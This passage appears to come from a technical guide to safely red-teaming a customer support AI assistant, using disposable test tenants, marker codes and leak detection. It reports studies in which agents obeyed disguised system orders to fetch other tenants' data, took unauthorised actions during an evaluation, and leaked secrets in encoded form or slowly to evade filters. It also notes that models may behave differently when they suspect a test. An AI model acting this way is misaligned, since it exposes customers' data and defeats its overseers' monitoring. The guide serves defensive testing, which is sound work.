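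Some effects of testing a live system are permanent. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses simulated versions of 281 tools from a production catalogue. It describes live tools as unsuitable for large tests because of rate limits, the risk of unintended changes to real customer data and the frequent lack of an isolated test environment. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about unreleased models, which could leak information or damage live systems during a test meant to predict such harm. Agents have already taken unauthorised actions online during a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

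Private data is the hardest problem, because it may enter the test before anyone can react. The assistant might answer a planted ticket by searching all orders and pulling a real shopper's address into the prompt. The address would then reach the model provider and the testers' logs, even if the attack failed. Test accounts reduce this risk but can't remove it. One thing testers want to know is whether shops are isolated from each other, and if they aren't, the next record the assistant opens may belong to a real person.

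Testers can check some of the live settings without involving the model. OWASP AI Exchange advises them to send tool calls straight to the layer that enforces permissions. For example, they could log in as one invented shop and request a refund on another invented shop's order. If the refund system refuses, an attacker who steers the model can't get that refund by the same route. Ordinary code makes this decision, so a few requests may be enough to test it, while an attack on the model might need hundreds.

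For attacks that do need the model, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* suggests adding tool failures and uncertainty to its simulator, then moving selected scenarios to staging versions of real applications, which are near-copies that developers use before a release. Tests on limited, closely monitored real-world work would come last, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences. Approval makes the test safer but less complete. If the person blocks a refund, the log still records the model's request, but the testers don't see what the assistant would have done next.

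### What the rules of engagement must settle

In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, the AI Research Center advises institutions to begin with the decision the test will inform. For the shop, this might be whether to let the assistant issue refunds without an employee's approval. The rules must then identify the exact application under test, including its model version, instructions, filters, memory and connected tools, because a result from last month's settings may not apply today.

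| Subject | What the rules must settle | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for the test and acts on the results | The head of customer support, with a named deputy |
| Authorisation | Written permission from every organisation whose systems the attack may touch | The software company, the shop, and the model, mail and payment providers |
| Targets | Which accounts, tools and addresses testers may attack, and which actions remain forbidden | Two invented shops and two test mailboxes, with no deletions and no refund above one euro |
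| Hours | When testers may attack, and how fast | Weekday mornings outside sales, one request at a time |
| Contacts | Whom testers call, and who can halt the test | The engineer on duty, who can switch off the assistant's tools |
| Evidence | What testers record, who may read it and when they delete it | Full tool logs in encrypted storage, which the testers delete after 90 days |
| Real data | What testers do when they meet it | Stop at once, make no further copies and call the shop's privacy officer |

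Authorisation often takes longest, because each provider has its own terms and may refuse. If one refuses, the testers can replace that provider's tool with a recording stub and state in their results that they didn't test the real connection. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report such gaps as findings, so nobody mistakes an untested connection for a safe one.

Good records also protect the testers. Google's rules require a detailed log of everything that happens in an exercise. With it, the defenders can tell the red team's activity from a real attack, and both sides can later compare what happened with what the defenders noticed. In the shop, the log would help an engineer decide whether a strange refund at 10.15 came from the test or from a criminal.

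The AI Research Center also recommends rules on whether testers may explore a serious flaw further once they have confirmed it, or must save the evidence and wait for permission. On a live system, waiting is usually wiser. One confirmed route into another shop's orders is enough for the company to begin repairs, and exploring further could expose a real shopper's record.

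## The case for disposable tenants in a production-like system

Testers who find a route into another shop's orders on the live system have to stop, but they can keep going if both shops are disposable tenants. With this setup, testers keep the application's real code, model, filters and permission checks, and replace only the people, the data and the consequences. An attack can still make the assistant email a price list to an outside address, but the testers wrote the list and own the mailbox.

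The real permission checks are worth keeping because data can reach the wrong place even when every check works as designed. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, gave AI agents a tool for reading hotel bookings. The agent named a hotel, and the server checked that the user had access to it. The test user had access to three hotels but was working on only one. When the researchers asked for another hotel's figures and gave an ordinary business reason, the agents requested them in 26 of 41 runs, and the server supplied them every time. A simulation that gave each user access to only one hotel would not have shown this.

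### A staging copy or the live service

Testers can create the tenants in a separate staging copy or inside the live service, next to paying customers. The staging copy keeps attacks away from customers, but its settings may have drifted from the live ones. The live service has the right settings, but attacks there could reach customers. How much the test tenants share with customers depends on how the company built each system.

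| Component | Tenant in a staging copy | Tenant in the live service |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Separate, if staging has its own index | Often one index for all customers, with a filter between them |
| Caches | Separate and nearly empty | A real shop's answer could reach a tester, or a planted answer could reach a real shop |
| Queues | Separate, unless staging sends its mail or jobs through the live queue | Test jobs wait in line with customers' jobs |
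| Model quota | Often shared, if both systems use one account with the model provider | Shared |
| Logs | Often shared, if the company collects all its logs in one place | Shared, so planted text reaches staff and any software that reads logs |
| Administrators' screens | Usually separate, though the same staff may use both | Test tickets appear beside real ones |

The shared parts are also where leaks between customers tend to happen. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, describes how data can leak through a shared search index and cites advice to give each tenant a separate index or a filtered section. Patel (2026), who runs a security testing firm, adds the semantic cache, which stores answers and reuses them when a new question resembles an old one. If the cache doesn't separate answers by shop, one shop can receive an answer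 written from another shop's documents. Ordinary testing rarely catches this, because it happens only when two shops ask similar questions.

A staging copy with two quiet test shops can reproduce that fault if the testers ask the similar questions themselves. In the live service, the same test might show a planted answer to a real shopper. Some attacks therefore belong in staging however careful the testers are. For example, the software company's staff may have an assistant that summarises tickets from every shop. A hostile ticket from an invented shop would reach a model with access to all the real shops' tickets. It makes sense to run such attacks in staging and repeat only the narrower ones in the live service, to find out whether the settings there differ.

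### Building two shops

The testers create shops A and B through the ordinary sign-up form, so both get the settings that any new customer gets. Older shops may have kept settings that the company no longer offers. The testers can copy those settings to B without copying any of the older shops' data.

Each shop needs invented people with different permissions, such as a shopper, a support employee and a manager who can read internal notes. One invented accountant should work for both shops, which recreates the situation in the hotel test, and one shopper should buy from both. In the hotel company's database, Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. The link with the most crossings led to a shared registry, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. If the support software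 also keeps one address record per shopper, an employee of shop B might see an address that the shopper gave only to shop A.

The assistant's own account needs the most care. SRLabs' *AI Security*, a security consultancy's description of its tests, gives the example of a support assistant that needs to read only the user's ticket and the public help articles. Its account can also read every ticket in the tenant and the internal wiki, call the user-administration system, and obtain a token that works outside the application. Giving the assistant a new account with only the permissions it needs would remove the fault the testers are looking for. If they reused the live account, an attack could reach real shops. A better choice is a new account with the same permissions, restricted to A and B. Where the testers can't restrict a permission this way, as with a token that works elsewhere, they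 need a staging copy with its own user directory.

Every account gets a fresh password or token that expires soon after the planned end of the test, so a credential that turns up in a log months later is useless. The testers also check that none of the credentials gives access to anything outside the two shops.

Each shop then gets its own price lists, return policies, internal notes and tickets, and each document carries its own marker value. The testers submit tickets through the web form and upload policies through the page that employees use. OWASP AI Exchange advises against writing test passages straight into the prompt, because that skips the software that splits documents, indexes them and attaches permissions. A fault in that software could expose shop B's price list even if the model and the search filter both work.

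Finally, the testers save a snapshot of both shops. They also record the versions of the model and software, the assistant's instructions, everyone's permissions, and the number of records in the database, index and memory. They can restore all of this before each attempt in staging, but only their own records in the live service, where a shared cache may also carry data over between attempts.

The shops need a label that tells staff they are tests, so that nobody phones an invented shopper about a late parcel. The assistant should not receive the label, since models may behave differently when their input suggests a test. The testers can put it in a field that appears on the administrators' screens but never enters the prompt.

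### Why copied customer data do not qualify

A copy of a real shop with the names removed would be quicker to make but not disposable, because its text would go to the model provider and into logs and search indexes, and the testers couldn't get it back. Baig and colleagues, who worked with real hotel data under their company's authority, counted everything that hosted models received as data leaving the company. In early runs this included reservation numbers, dates and hotel names. For the last 135 runs they replaced the numbers and names with aliases, and they removed the tool that could look up guests.

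Removing names also leaves other clues to who the customer is. A ticket about a cake for the mayor's daughter's wedding identifies the customer to anyone in town. *MemCut* (2026) measured a related problem in assistants with long-term memory. After researchers deleted the passages in which 456 facts had been disclosed, along with the records derived from them, the facts could still be recovered in 85% to 99% of cases. Most of the evidence for them was in other conversations. The study concerned deletion, but someone anonymising a shop's tickets also has to deal with clues scattered across them.

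Search indexes add another copy of the text. To find passages by meaning, the software turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) converted embeddings of 98 short biographies back into text and recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. Their method almost completely failed on intensive care notes, so the risk depends on the text. A team that indexes real tickets before masking them may still leave names in the index.

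Copied data also obscure the source of a leak. If B's price list is copied from a real shop and its contents appear in A's chat, the testers can't tell whether they came from the invented shop or the real one. The testers can still take statistics from real shops, such as the number of orders and the usual ticket length, and write new text to match.

### Shop A asks for shop B's document

Suppose B holds a supplier's price list and A does not. The testers first check that the search works. B's manager asks the assistant for a price on the list and gets it, and an employee of A asks about one of A's own documents and gets an answer. Baig and colleagues used a similar control when they tested isolation in their hotel system. One user with no permissions received no records, and another received only the records he was entitled to, which showed that the server wasn't just returning nothing to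 everyone.

A's employee then asks the assistant for the supplier's price, and the assistant replies that it can't find one. This is a good answer, but it has several possible explanations. The search filter may have withheld B's list, the list may have ranked too low to be fetched, or the model may have received the whole list and left it out of its answer.

To find out, the testers bypass the model. Using A's credentials, they send a search for the price list straight to the retriever, the software that finds passages for the prompt, and read what it returns. By OWASP AI Exchange's standard, the system fails the test if the results include B's list, even if the assistant declined to use it. In normal use, that passage would go into the prompt of A's employee, then to the model provider and perhaps into A's logs.

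A model's refusal is also weak protection because it can disappear when the company changes models. Baig and colleagues ordered agents to fetch another hotel's data, disguising the order as a message from the system. Where the tool allowed such requests, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in all 18 of their runs, while Claude Opus 5 obeyed in none of 13 and three versions of GPT-5.6 in none of 15. If the company switched to a cheaper model, a retriever that had been returning B's documents all along could start to cause visible leaks.

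Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, ran the retrieval test on a larger scale. They created three invented tenants with 100 documents each and ran 300 searches across the boundaries, such as a finance user looking for engineering documents. They counted a search as a leak if it returned a forbidden passage. Between 98% and 100% of the searches leaked without a permission filter, and none leaked with one. The high leak rate is unsurprising, since a search engine with no filter returns the closest match regardless of who owns it, and it isn't a measure of how many real products lack a filter. The experiment is more useful for showing that the test can distinguish a working boundary from a missing one.

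The testers should also check how the retriever identifies the shop making a request. Patel recommends staying logged in as one tenant and changing the tenant named in the request. If A's employee can get B's list by naming B, the server uses the request instead of the login to identify the tenant. A single search through the normal chat window might not reveal this.

Sometimes the retriever returns none of B's data, but the assistant still quotes B's price to A. The passage must then have reached A another way, perhaps through the semantic cache, the assistant's memory or another tool. The testers can check each of these separately for B's marker. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) likewise measured leaks through shared logs and the search database's credentials, as well as through the chat.

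In the live service, the direct search could expose real shops' documents. If the retriever has no filter, a request for the ten best matches could return nine of them. The testers should therefore run the search in staging first. When they repeat it in the live service, they can search for a phrase that occurs only in B's list and ask for a single result.

The code that decides whether a test has passed needs checking too. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their isolation tests recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned, so it could never have failed. Testers can catch this in staging by switching off the filter once and confirming that the test reports a leak.

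### What vendors allow

A software company can create tenants in its own product whenever it likes. Outside researchers, and companies whose assistant runs on someone else's platform, need the vendor's permission. Many large vendors publish standing rules so that testers don't have to ask each time. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for penetration tests of its Azure cloud service in June 2017, but testers must still follow its rules.

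Those rules suit the two-shop design because Microsoft encourages researchers to prove leaks with their own trial tenants. An earlier version, Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, explained that researchers should keep to their own data because customers often share the same infrastructure. A researcher who owns both the attacking tenant and the target tenant can prove a leak without exposing anyone else's data.

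Microsoft's current rules also encourage attempts to get past an AI system's restrictions, as long as testers stay within their own tenant or have explicit permission. They prohibit several things that a real attacker would do next:

- reading or storing data that belongs to Microsoft or its customers, including system logs
- using other people's credentials, even ones that somebody has already leaked publicly
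- denial-of-service tests and automated tests that generate excessive traffic
- any further step after the first proof, such as exploring internal networks or running more code

Under the last rule, a researcher who finds that the assistant in A reveals one of B's documents can report it but can't investigate how much else the same fault exposes. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt any attack, including a permitted one, so its security staff, and not the assistant's own defences, may have stopped a blocked attempt.

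In early 2026 Microsoft ran a reward programme for flaws in its Copilot assistant. It asked participants to put the string "MSOBB" in their account or tenant names where possible, and to report the conversation ID so that staff could find the conversation. Prompt injections that affected only the attacker did not normally earn a reward, so a researcher with a single account would struggle to demonstrate one that qualified. A second account lets the researcher show the effect on another user without involving a stranger.

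A vendor's permission covers only its own systems. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, Microsoft promises not to take legal action over good-faith research or accidental violations, but it can't make that promise for third parties. Google says the same of Google-branded sites that its suppliers or partners run. Smaller vendors have similar rules. OnePlan, for instance, permits a few trial tenants for cross-tenant tests and forbids access to other customers' data.

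### Taking the shops down

When the test ends, the testers revoke the credentials before deleting the data, so that nothing can write new data during the deletion. They keep one account for the checks and revoke it last. They try each revoked credential to confirm that the system refuses it. Revocation may not be enough if agents can leave messages for one another. SRLabs warns that a channel between two agents can survive both the loss of its credentials and a rebuild of the machine.

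The testers then delete the shops with the same function a departing customer would use. The data are invented, so any left behind harm nobody's privacy, but a leftover ticket could still trigger an attack or distort the next test.

Deletion often misses copies that the assistant made itself. An assistant with memory may summarise a ticket, and deleting the ticket leaves the summary in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that tools for deleting a memory typically remove the item the user can see and leave its summaries and embeddings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in conversations and then deleted only the original text. Where the assistant had stored summaries, it still revealed the code in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as when they deleted nothing. It never revealed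 the code when they also cleaned or removed the summaries.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. One copy of an agent saw a secret in a message that the researchers then deleted, and an otherwise identical copy never saw the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first copy in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. The researchers deliberately left a summary that repeated the secret word for word, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary products. Their scoring program also missed some disclosures because the model put the secret in an unexpected part of its reply. Testers who ask an assistant for a deleted marker should therefore search the whole reply.

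Asking the assistant for deleted data is only a partial check, because the data may remain in places the assistant no longer searches. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a database for embeddings. Its normal interface returned nothing for the deleted records, yet all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that the delete function of mem0, a popular memory tool, copied the deleted text into a history table. Baig and colleagues found live records in the hotel database that belonged to tenants the company had marked as deleted.

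To prove that teardown worked, the testers have to check each place where data could remain. They search the database, memory, history tables and index files for the markers, and compare the number of records with the number at the start. They empty the caches, or wait for the entries to expire, and then repeat the questions that filled them. They list the scheduled jobs and cancel any that belong to tenant A or B, because a weekly summary email could otherwise run the assistant on planted text after the test. Running the same searches before deletion also helps, because an empty result afterwards is evidence of deletion only if the search could find the marker while it was there.

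Test shops are harder to delete from backups, because companies seldom edit them. The testers can exclude the shops from backups at the start, or record when the last backup containing them expires. Until then, anyone who restores a backup containing the shops has to delete them again.

The company can also encrypt everything in a test shop with one key and destroy the key afterwards, which makes copies in backups unreadable too. It matters what the key covers. Ameur and colleagues found that with a separate key for each record, an attacker who had all the files and the remaining keys still recovered 67 of 71 deleted secrets, because the assistant had copied them into other records. Their own method links the keys, so that destroying one makes everything derived from that record unreadable. The attacker recovered no secrets under this method, but it can also destroy a lot of useful memory.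 A disposable shop avoids that trade-off because nobody wants to keep any of its data. The key has to disappear completely, though, and Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave it on the disk.

Testers on a rented service can't inspect index files or backups, so they can only check deletion through the interface, which *Ghost Echoes* (2026) calls a weaker guarantee. The paper reports that deleted items can still influence which remaining items a search returns. In a shared index, an invented shop might therefore slightly affect real customers' searches even after it is deleted, which is another reason to plant large document collections only in staging.

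### A new shop is unlike an old one

A shop created on Monday has no history, which could hide some faults from testers. It has 20 orders, no former employees and no half-finished migration from an older system. In the hotel data, one link between tables crossed from one tenant to another in only 0.0014% of rows, or about one in 71,000, while another link from the same table did so in almost 16%. Testers would probably reproduce the second fault in a small shop and miss the first. These figures come from a single company's database, but rare leftovers of this sort are likely in any system that has run for years.

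The size of the database also changes what the assistant reads. Arceo and Narsing tested a database that searches all tenants' passages first and removes the forbidden ones afterwards. The user got all the relevant results when the index held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000, because other tenants' passages crowded out the rest. The filter leaked nothing at either size. The same crowding would keep out planted tickets, so an attack could look far more dangerous in a small staging copy than it would be in the live service. Databases that apply the filter during the search don't have this problem.

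Testers can make the shops less artificial by using a program to write thousands of orders and tickets in the proportions found in real shops. They can crowd the index by adding dozens of other invented tenants to the staging copy. They can also let invented shoppers use the assistant for a few weeks before the first attack, so that its memory and caches fill up. Testers can add the oddities that old systems collect, such as an order with no owner, a former employee who still has an account, and a document whose permissions changed after indexing, but they will miss any that nobody thought of.

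For the rest, the company can examine the real database without attacking it. Baig and colleagues found the one-in-71,000 crossings with read-only queries on a copy of the production database. The queries returned only counts and proportions, with no guest details. The support company could run similar counts across its real shops, then recreate each fault in A and B and test whether the assistant can be made to exploit it.

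## Proving a leak with marker values

Suppose the assistant tells an employee of shop A that shop B pays its supplier 19.90 euros for a kettle. The price may come from B's price list, or the model may have guessed it. To find out whether the assistant is leaking the list, the testers can put a random code in it beforehand, for example as the kettle's order reference. If the code appears in A's chat, the text almost certainly came from B's list, and the testers have proved the leak without exposing anyone's real prices.

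Security teams planted fake secrets long before language models. A honeytoken is a fake item, such as a customer record or a password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it suggests an intruder. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea. Juels and Rivest later extended it to password databases, where a thief who tries a decoy password sets off an alarm.

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini and colleagues tested what models memorise by planting random codes in a model's training data. They then ranked each planted code among all possible codes of the same format, from most to least likely according to the model. If there are N possible codes and the planted one ranks r, its "exposure" is log₂N − log₂r. With 1,024 possible codes, rank 1 gives an exposure of 10 and rank 512 gives 1. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's production model for suggesting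 text. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure because it can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the code.

Someone testing a finished application usually can't see those probabilities, so they look for the code itself. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) planted marked credentials in copies of OpenClaw and two related assistants, then ran 406 attack tasks and checked whether a marker came out through a channel where it didn't belong. By this test, 20% to 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the assistant and the model.

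### Generating, registering and placing markers

A marker should come from the computer's secure random generator, because people and language models tend to favour certain patterns when they make up codes. Sixty-four random bits make 16 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), which fit in an order reference. Patel uses 96 bits and puts the code in an ordinary sentence as a project name.

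Yang, Na and Choi (2026) used a much weaker marker, an invented birthday, in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*. ChatGPT put the date into a web address, and it appeared in the log of a server the researchers controlled. That was enough for a single staged demonstration because they had designed the request themselves. But a century contains only about 36,500 dates, so the same date could easily reach a busy log from another source.

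Before planting a marker, the testers enter it in a registry. The entry for B's price list might record that the code is in the kettle's row, that a tester uploaded the list through the employees' page on Monday, and that only B's manager and accountant may read it. The permitted readers matter because the same code can be harmless in one conversation and a breach in another. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) similarly checks first whether a message discloses a secret, then separately whether the recipient was allowed to have it. The testers keep the registry where the assistant can't search it, because a marker could otherwise leak from the registry instead of the document.

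Testers give each document, tenant and channel (a route by which text enters the application) its own marker. If they upload the price list and also attach it to a ticket, the two copies carry different markers, so a leaked marker shows which copy got out. Long documents need several markers because the search software splits them into passages, and a marker on the first page won't appear in a passage from the tenth.

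The testers also have to put the code where it will survive ordinary processing. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) planted codes in content that agents read, so that a model provider could search its logs for a code and find the account behind an agent. When they put a filter between the server's replies and the agent in their hacking exercises, codes in file names and visible text reached the model more often than codes in metadata or hidden fields. In a price list, a good place for the code is therefore a value that a useful answer has to include, such as the order reference.

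### How often a marker matches by chance

A marker of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values. If the testers compare n markers with N random strings of the same length, the expected number of chance matches is nN/2ᵇ. When they compare whole markers, the probability of at least one chance match is about 1 − e^(−nN/2ᵇ).

If testers compare 1,000 random 64-bit markers with a trillion random strings, they should expect about 0.00005 accidental matches (10¹⁵ divided by 1.8 × 10¹⁹). A search for a 16-character code compares roughly one string for each character of text, so a trillion comparisons would take about a terabyte of random hexadecimal text, which few tests would produce. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so testers who search for one among 10,000 random four-digit numbers should expect one accidental match and have a 63% chance of at least one.

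An attack can also send a marker in pieces, but a single piece is weaker evidence of a leak than the whole marker because it is more likely to match unrelated text by chance. If a 64-bit marker is split into four equal pieces, each piece is 16 bits, or four hexadecimal characters, and has only 65,536 possible values.

| What counts as a hit | Random strings searched | Chance of a false hit |
|---|---|---|
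| A four-digit code | 10,000 four-digit numbers | 63% |
| Any of 1,000 whole 64-bit markers | A trillion 64-bit strings | 0.005% |
| Any piece of a single 64-bit marker | 10,000 16-bit strings | 46% |
| Any piece of any of 1,000 markers | 100 16-bit strings | 99.8% |
| All four pieces of one of 1,000 markers, scattered in any order | 10,000 16-bit strings | 33% |
| All four pieces of one of 1,000 markers, in order and side by side | 10,000 16-bit strings | Less than one in a trillion |

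With 1,000 markers there are 4,000 pieces, so a random string of the same length as a piece has about a 6% chance of matching one. False matches are more likely in real text, because a piece might read "2026" or "face". Testers can treat a single piece as a reason to read that run's log, and claim proof of a leak only when all four pieces appear in order. If they expect splitting, they can also plant longer markers. A 256-bit marker cut into four gives 64-bit pieces, each as distinctive as an ordinary marker.

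### Searching the logs and tracing a hit

After the attack, the testers search everywhere the text could have gone, including the reply, tool calls, outgoing messages, memory, files and logs. Niu and colleagues scan nine such channels.

Searching only the final answers can miss most leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents in which a coordinator hands out work. Private data that the task didn't require appeared somewhere in 68.9% of runs but reached the final answer in only 27.2%, so checking only the answers would have missed about three fifths of the affected runs. Many of these disclosures were messages between agents in the same system, which are less serious than messages to an attacker.

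Testers should check tool calls for marker values as carefully as they check replies. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a detector that reads the model's text, and in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* they call secrets in tool-call arguments a "severe structural blind spot" in their design. The support assistant sends email through a tool call, so a search of the chat alone could miss a price list being emailed to an attacker.

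When testers find a marker, they can use the registry to trace it to one document. The timestamps in the logs then show its route, perhaps from the retriever into the prompt and then into an email. Testers need the whole route because the registry identifies the source of the text but not the component at fault. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a study of malicious tools, used markers to detect disclosures but still had to work out whether the tool or the agent had made them. It attributed disclosures in 108 of 153 runs to the tool, after setting aside six in which only the agent had passed on protected text.

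### Controls

Testers run a positive control to check that they would see a leak if one happened. When B's manager asks for the kettle's order reference, the code should appear in the reply and in the prompt log. The manager then asks the assistant to email the reference to a test mailbox, and the testers confirm that their search finds the code in the tool log too. Arceo and Narsing ran this kind of control, with 300 permitted searches alongside the 300 forbidden ones.

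As a negative control, the testers generate a few extra markers and enter them in the registry but never plant them. If the search finds one, either the registry has leaked into the logs or the matching rule is too loose.

The testers should also run the ordinary task without an attack, because a marker can turn up for innocent reasons. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, planted a fake key on a test server where attacking agents were likely to look. In one run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake one, and the server cut it off as an attacker. This was a single case with a small model, but it undermines the assumption behind honeytokens that only intruders touch them.

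### Reading, repeating and sending

The assistant reads a marker when the marker's code enters its prompt. This is normal in B's own chat, but in A's chat it is already an isolation failure.

Repeating a marker in a reply discloses something only if the recipient isn't permitted to read it. The employee who receives the marker may notice the mistake and report it.

Sending is usually the most serious finding because the code leaves through a tool, such as email or a web request, and can reach an attacker who has no account in either shop. The employee at the screen may see nothing unusual. If a recording stub has replaced the email tool, the log proves only that the assistant tried to send the code. To prove delivery, the tester must find the message in the test mailbox.

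El Yagoubi and colleagues similarly distinguish exposure inside the system, leakage across a boundary and real harm, such as an attacker reading the leaked data. They measure leakage as a stand-in for potential harm. A test with invented prices can't show what a competitor would have done with real ones.

Testers can mistake repetition for a successful attack when they search for words that the attack itself contains. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that the gap between two measured success rates, 39% and 7%, only reflected how often the model quoted each attack's text, and drew no conclusion from it. One of Patel's sample scripts has the same weakness. It puts the beginning of a marker into a question and counts any reply containing that beginning as a leak, so a model that just repeated the question would fail. Nguyen and colleagues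 told their judging model to count an attack as successful only if the planted instructions influenced what the agent did, not if the agent just noticed or quoted them. The simplest precaution is to put markers in the protected data and never in the attack.

### Leaks that leave the marker behind

Finding no marker doesn't prove that nothing leaked. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested two open-source detection programs, Vigil and Rebuff, on 11,000 attacks that had made a GPT-3.5 application reveal its secret instructions. Each program put a random marker in front of the instructions and searched the replies for it. With default settings, Vigil's search caught none of the attacks and Rebuff's caught at most about 1% of any type, because the model revealed its instructions but left out the marker.

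The researchers suspect that the model didn't treat the code as part of its instructions, and that it read the special characters around Vigil's code as a programmer's comment. Moving the code between two sentences barely helped. When they added a line saying that the code was secret and explaining when to include it, Rebuff caught 41% to 94% of attacks, depending on the type. Newer models may behave differently, and the extra line also changes the application under test. Gakh and Bahsi point out that searching the reply for the text of the instructions themselves is a more direct check.

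Attackers can also disguise a marker by encoding it. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), attacks got GPT-4o to send out an encoded secret in 56.7% of attempts with no defence, and in 50.0% when a filter searched for the exact string. A filter that first undid the expected encodings reduced this to zero, but 33.3% of attempts with other encodings still got past it. A tester's search for a marker can likewise miss copies in any encoding it doesn't decode.

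Chauhan and Revankar's search for decoy credentials caught 30% of single-message attacks and raised no false alarms. A similar method caught only 6% of 50 invented conversations in which attackers leaked a secret slowly over 20 turns. A decoy can also fail because the attacker takes a real credential instead. If the assistant can see m real credentials and k decoys, an attacker who picks one at random takes a decoy with probability k/(m + k). In a disposable tenant every credential is invented, so m is zero and this problem disappears, but attackers can still avoid detection by encoding a decoy or leaking it slowly.

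Many leaks involve no disguise, but the marker can still be lost. Chocron and colleagues note that a voice application may mishear a code, a browsing agent may strip it out of a page, and an agent with a full prompt may lose it when replacing old messages with summaries. Translation usually preserves a random code but may change a marker made of ordinary words. The assistant can also leak the important part of a document without its marker, for example by telling A's employee that B pays about 20 euros for kettles.

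### Better matching and invented facts

Testers can find some of these leaks by cleaning up the text before searching it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) removes everything except letters and digits, so spaces or hyphens inside a 16-character secret don't hide it. It also decodes suitable pieces of text once from base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. Testers can add decoding for other encodings they expect, and keep the original logs so they can search again when they learn of a new one.

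Applications often produce replies in chunks, which can split a marker. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) solves this by searching each chunk together with the one before it. This finds every split marker if the chunks are at least as long as the longest marker.

To catch paraphrased leaks, testers need markers they can recognise even when the wording changes. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests private example data with random codes, rare words and false facts, such as the sun rising in the west. An invented shop can use less absurd facts. For B's supplier, the testers might invent a warehouse town, a minimum order, a discount and a sales contact's surname, choosing each at random from 20 plausible options. If A's assistant gives all four correctly in French, it has leaked the document even though the code is missing.

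A model that guessed at random would get all four right about once in 160,000 tries, and at least three right about once in 2,000. A lucky guess is therefore far more likely than with a 64-bit code, and these odds assume that the model has no better way to guess. The testers can check that assumption by putting the same questions to a third invented shop in a system where nobody has ever stored the document.

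Chocron and colleagues tested a subtler kind of marker. They gave each conversation, web page or hacking exercise five properties, such as a certain tone or layout, and trained programs to recognise them. At the settings they highlight, the programs recognised 96% to 97% of marked items, or 83% to 96% after a model had rephrased them, and wrongly matched 1.5% to 10.6% of unmarked items. Someone who knew the list of possible properties could cut recognition in conversations to 19% by rewriting them. The method is accurate enough to pick out suspicious runs for a person to read, but too error-prone to prove a leak by itself.

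*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* searches for exact matches first, then for recognisable formats such as valid card numbers, and finally asks a language model whether the remaining text means the same as the secret. It records which method found each disclosure. Testers who do the same can report an exact match as proof and a match found only by the model as a lead to check.

### Whether an obvious marker changes the model's behaviour

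The marker Kahadze put in OpenClaw's instructions began with "SYSTEM_CANARY", followed by a date and four more characters, so anyone reading it could tell what it was for. Chauhan and Revankar warn that attackers can recognise markers built from a template by their opening characters, length or randomness. A model might recognise them too. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) treats obviously fake telephone numbers and generic names as signs that could reveal a test.

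The comparisons of simulated and live tests showed that there is mixed evidence on how models behave once they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* adds experiments that altered this awareness directly. In one, the change affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing such awareness in the written reasoning of open-weight models had little or no effect on their answers.

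There is more direct evidence that a marker can fail because it looks like clutter, or cause a false alarm because it looks like something the agent should use. In Gakh and Bahsi's experiment, the model left out codes wrapped in special characters, so an artificial marker hid a real leak. In Ghifiardi's, a fake key that looked useful attracted an agent that didn't need it. Ghifiardi's attacking agents also ignored decoys placed away from their route, but used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions when it replaced a real leaked key.

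None of these studies compared the same attack on the same document with an obvious marker and a natural-looking one. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) repeated its tests with fake secrets in six formats, including access keys and database addresses, to check that its results didn't depend on a single template. Testers of the support assistant could do something similar with little extra work. They could put a code labelled as a marker in B's price list for half of the attempts, and an unlabelled code that looks like the shop's usual order references for the other half. If leaks are more common in one half than chance would explain, the marker's appearance is affecting the result.

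## Detecting outbound requests with a callback collector

If the assistant emails B's price list to an attacker, the testers find the marker in their test mailbox. The assistant can also leak the list by opening a web page, because the page's address can contain text from the list. When an application requests an address ending in the kettle's order reference, the site's owner can read the reference in the server's log. A callback collector is a site that the testers own so that they can read that log themselves.

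### Why the reply is poor evidence

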